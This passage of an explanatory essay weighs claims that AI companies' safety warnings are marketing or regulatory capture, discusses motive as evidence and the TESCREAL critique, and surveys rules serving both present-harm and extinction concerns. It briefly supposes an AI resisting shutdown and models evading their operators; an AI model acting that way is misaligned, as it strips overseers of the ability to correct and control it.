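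Anthropic's listing in November raised a record sum, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten investors. The company also delayed training its next model that month, but if GZERO Media is right about the data centres, the delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many of Anthropic's chips were idle.

The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test, because anyone can read a proposed rule and work out whom it would hurt. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million. A rule that applied to both would protect the larger company, unless it exempted small companies. California's SB 53, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Critics who fear a cartel should therefore check the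 exemptions in any federal law.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that all these stories are "clearly false". He gives three reasons:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey were academics, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.
- The company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies.
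- As plots, these would be very stupid.

The first two are good evidence that the companies didn't invent the worry. Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity, for example, dates from February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. But someone can sincerely hold a belief for years and later profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more. AI regulation could have both kinds of supporter, and Amodei could be both.

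The claim that a plot would be stupid is the least convincing, since companies have done stupid things before. Still, the plan would have to frighten the public enough to get rules that hurt rivals, but not enough to get the ban on superintelligence that many Americans told pollsters they wanted.

### What a motive can and cannot show

A speaker's motive matters when the speaker's word is the evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She expects a company head to issue warnings 90% of the time if AI is seriously dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. A warning should then raise her estimate to 25%. If she learns that he would issue warnings 90% of the time either way, because they attract investors, his warning isn't evidence for or against the danger, and her estimate should stay at 10% rather than fall to zero.

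People can check an argument's premises for themselves, whoever benefits from it. Whether a capable AI would resist being shut down doesn't depend on who owns shares in Anthropic. Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence is no weaker because it suits an AI company, and Thorstad's and Gallow's objections would be no weaker if such a company had paid for them.

People on every side also have apparent motives for their positions. Clegg worked for Meta when he dismissed "futuristic" predictions, and a company that wants to release models quickly benefits when such predictions are dismissed. Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on the character of people who raise an alarm, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of those people's advice.

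A company's financial interest does bear on its credibility when it reports something outsiders can't check, such as the results of its internal tests, and people then have good reason to want independent evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published days after Amodei's essay, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and points out that Amodei's company was winning that race. Karpf is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection is stronger than the charge of marketing because it rests on a conflict of interest, which exists whether or not Amodei is sincere.

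### The critique by Gebru and Torres

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in a 2024 paper. They argue that both the race to build AGI and the fear of extinction come from a bundle of overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of most of these ideologies look forward to technology transforming humanity, and longtermists believe that improving the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the 20th-century eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They think the bundle leads wealthy people to pursue a technological utopia while marginalized people suffer the harms.

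The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) describes longtermism as the main ideology AI companies use to launder their reputations. She argues that it presents AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project and encourages people to play down the industry's harms and its damage to the environment.

One response is that an idea's origins don't make it false. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were all eugenicists, and they developed much of modern statistics, including methods that Hoes and Gilardi rely on. The bundle also includes people with opposite aims, as some want superintelligence as soon as possible and others want to ban it. Many people who fear extinction have no connection with any of these movements. Steve Bannon, for example, signed the call for a ban. Jones's calculation also supports heavy spending on safety, even though it counts only people alive today.

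The critique is more persuasive about priorities. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument about the size of the future could neglect people being harmed now. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended task, but a system meant to do everything has no such task, so nobody can say what testing it properly would involve. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead.

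### Rules that serve both concerns

Several writers think the two camps could support many of the same rules. Richards and colleagues say that work on present problems, such as the military misuse of AI, would also help against longer-term existential risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan likewise suggest that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives one reason, which is also part of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis: present harms may leave society less able to withstand other dangers.

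Some rules address both present harms and the risk of extinction. If companies had to report serious incidents, let independent testers examine their models and protect employees who speak out, regulators would learn about biased lending software as well as models that evade their operators. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way, since its examples of systemic risk include both kinds of harm.

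Other rules address only present harms or only catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers the most advanced models, so it would miss a small program that unfairly rejects job applicants. A law on hiring software would do nothing about engineered viruses. The two camps can also want opposite policies. Some people who worry about the power of large companies want developers to publish their models so that anyone can study and use them. Many people who worry about catastrophe want to keep the most capable models private, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

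Despite their quarrel, the two camps partly agree about AGI itself. Gebru and Torres advise researchers not to try to build it, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares.
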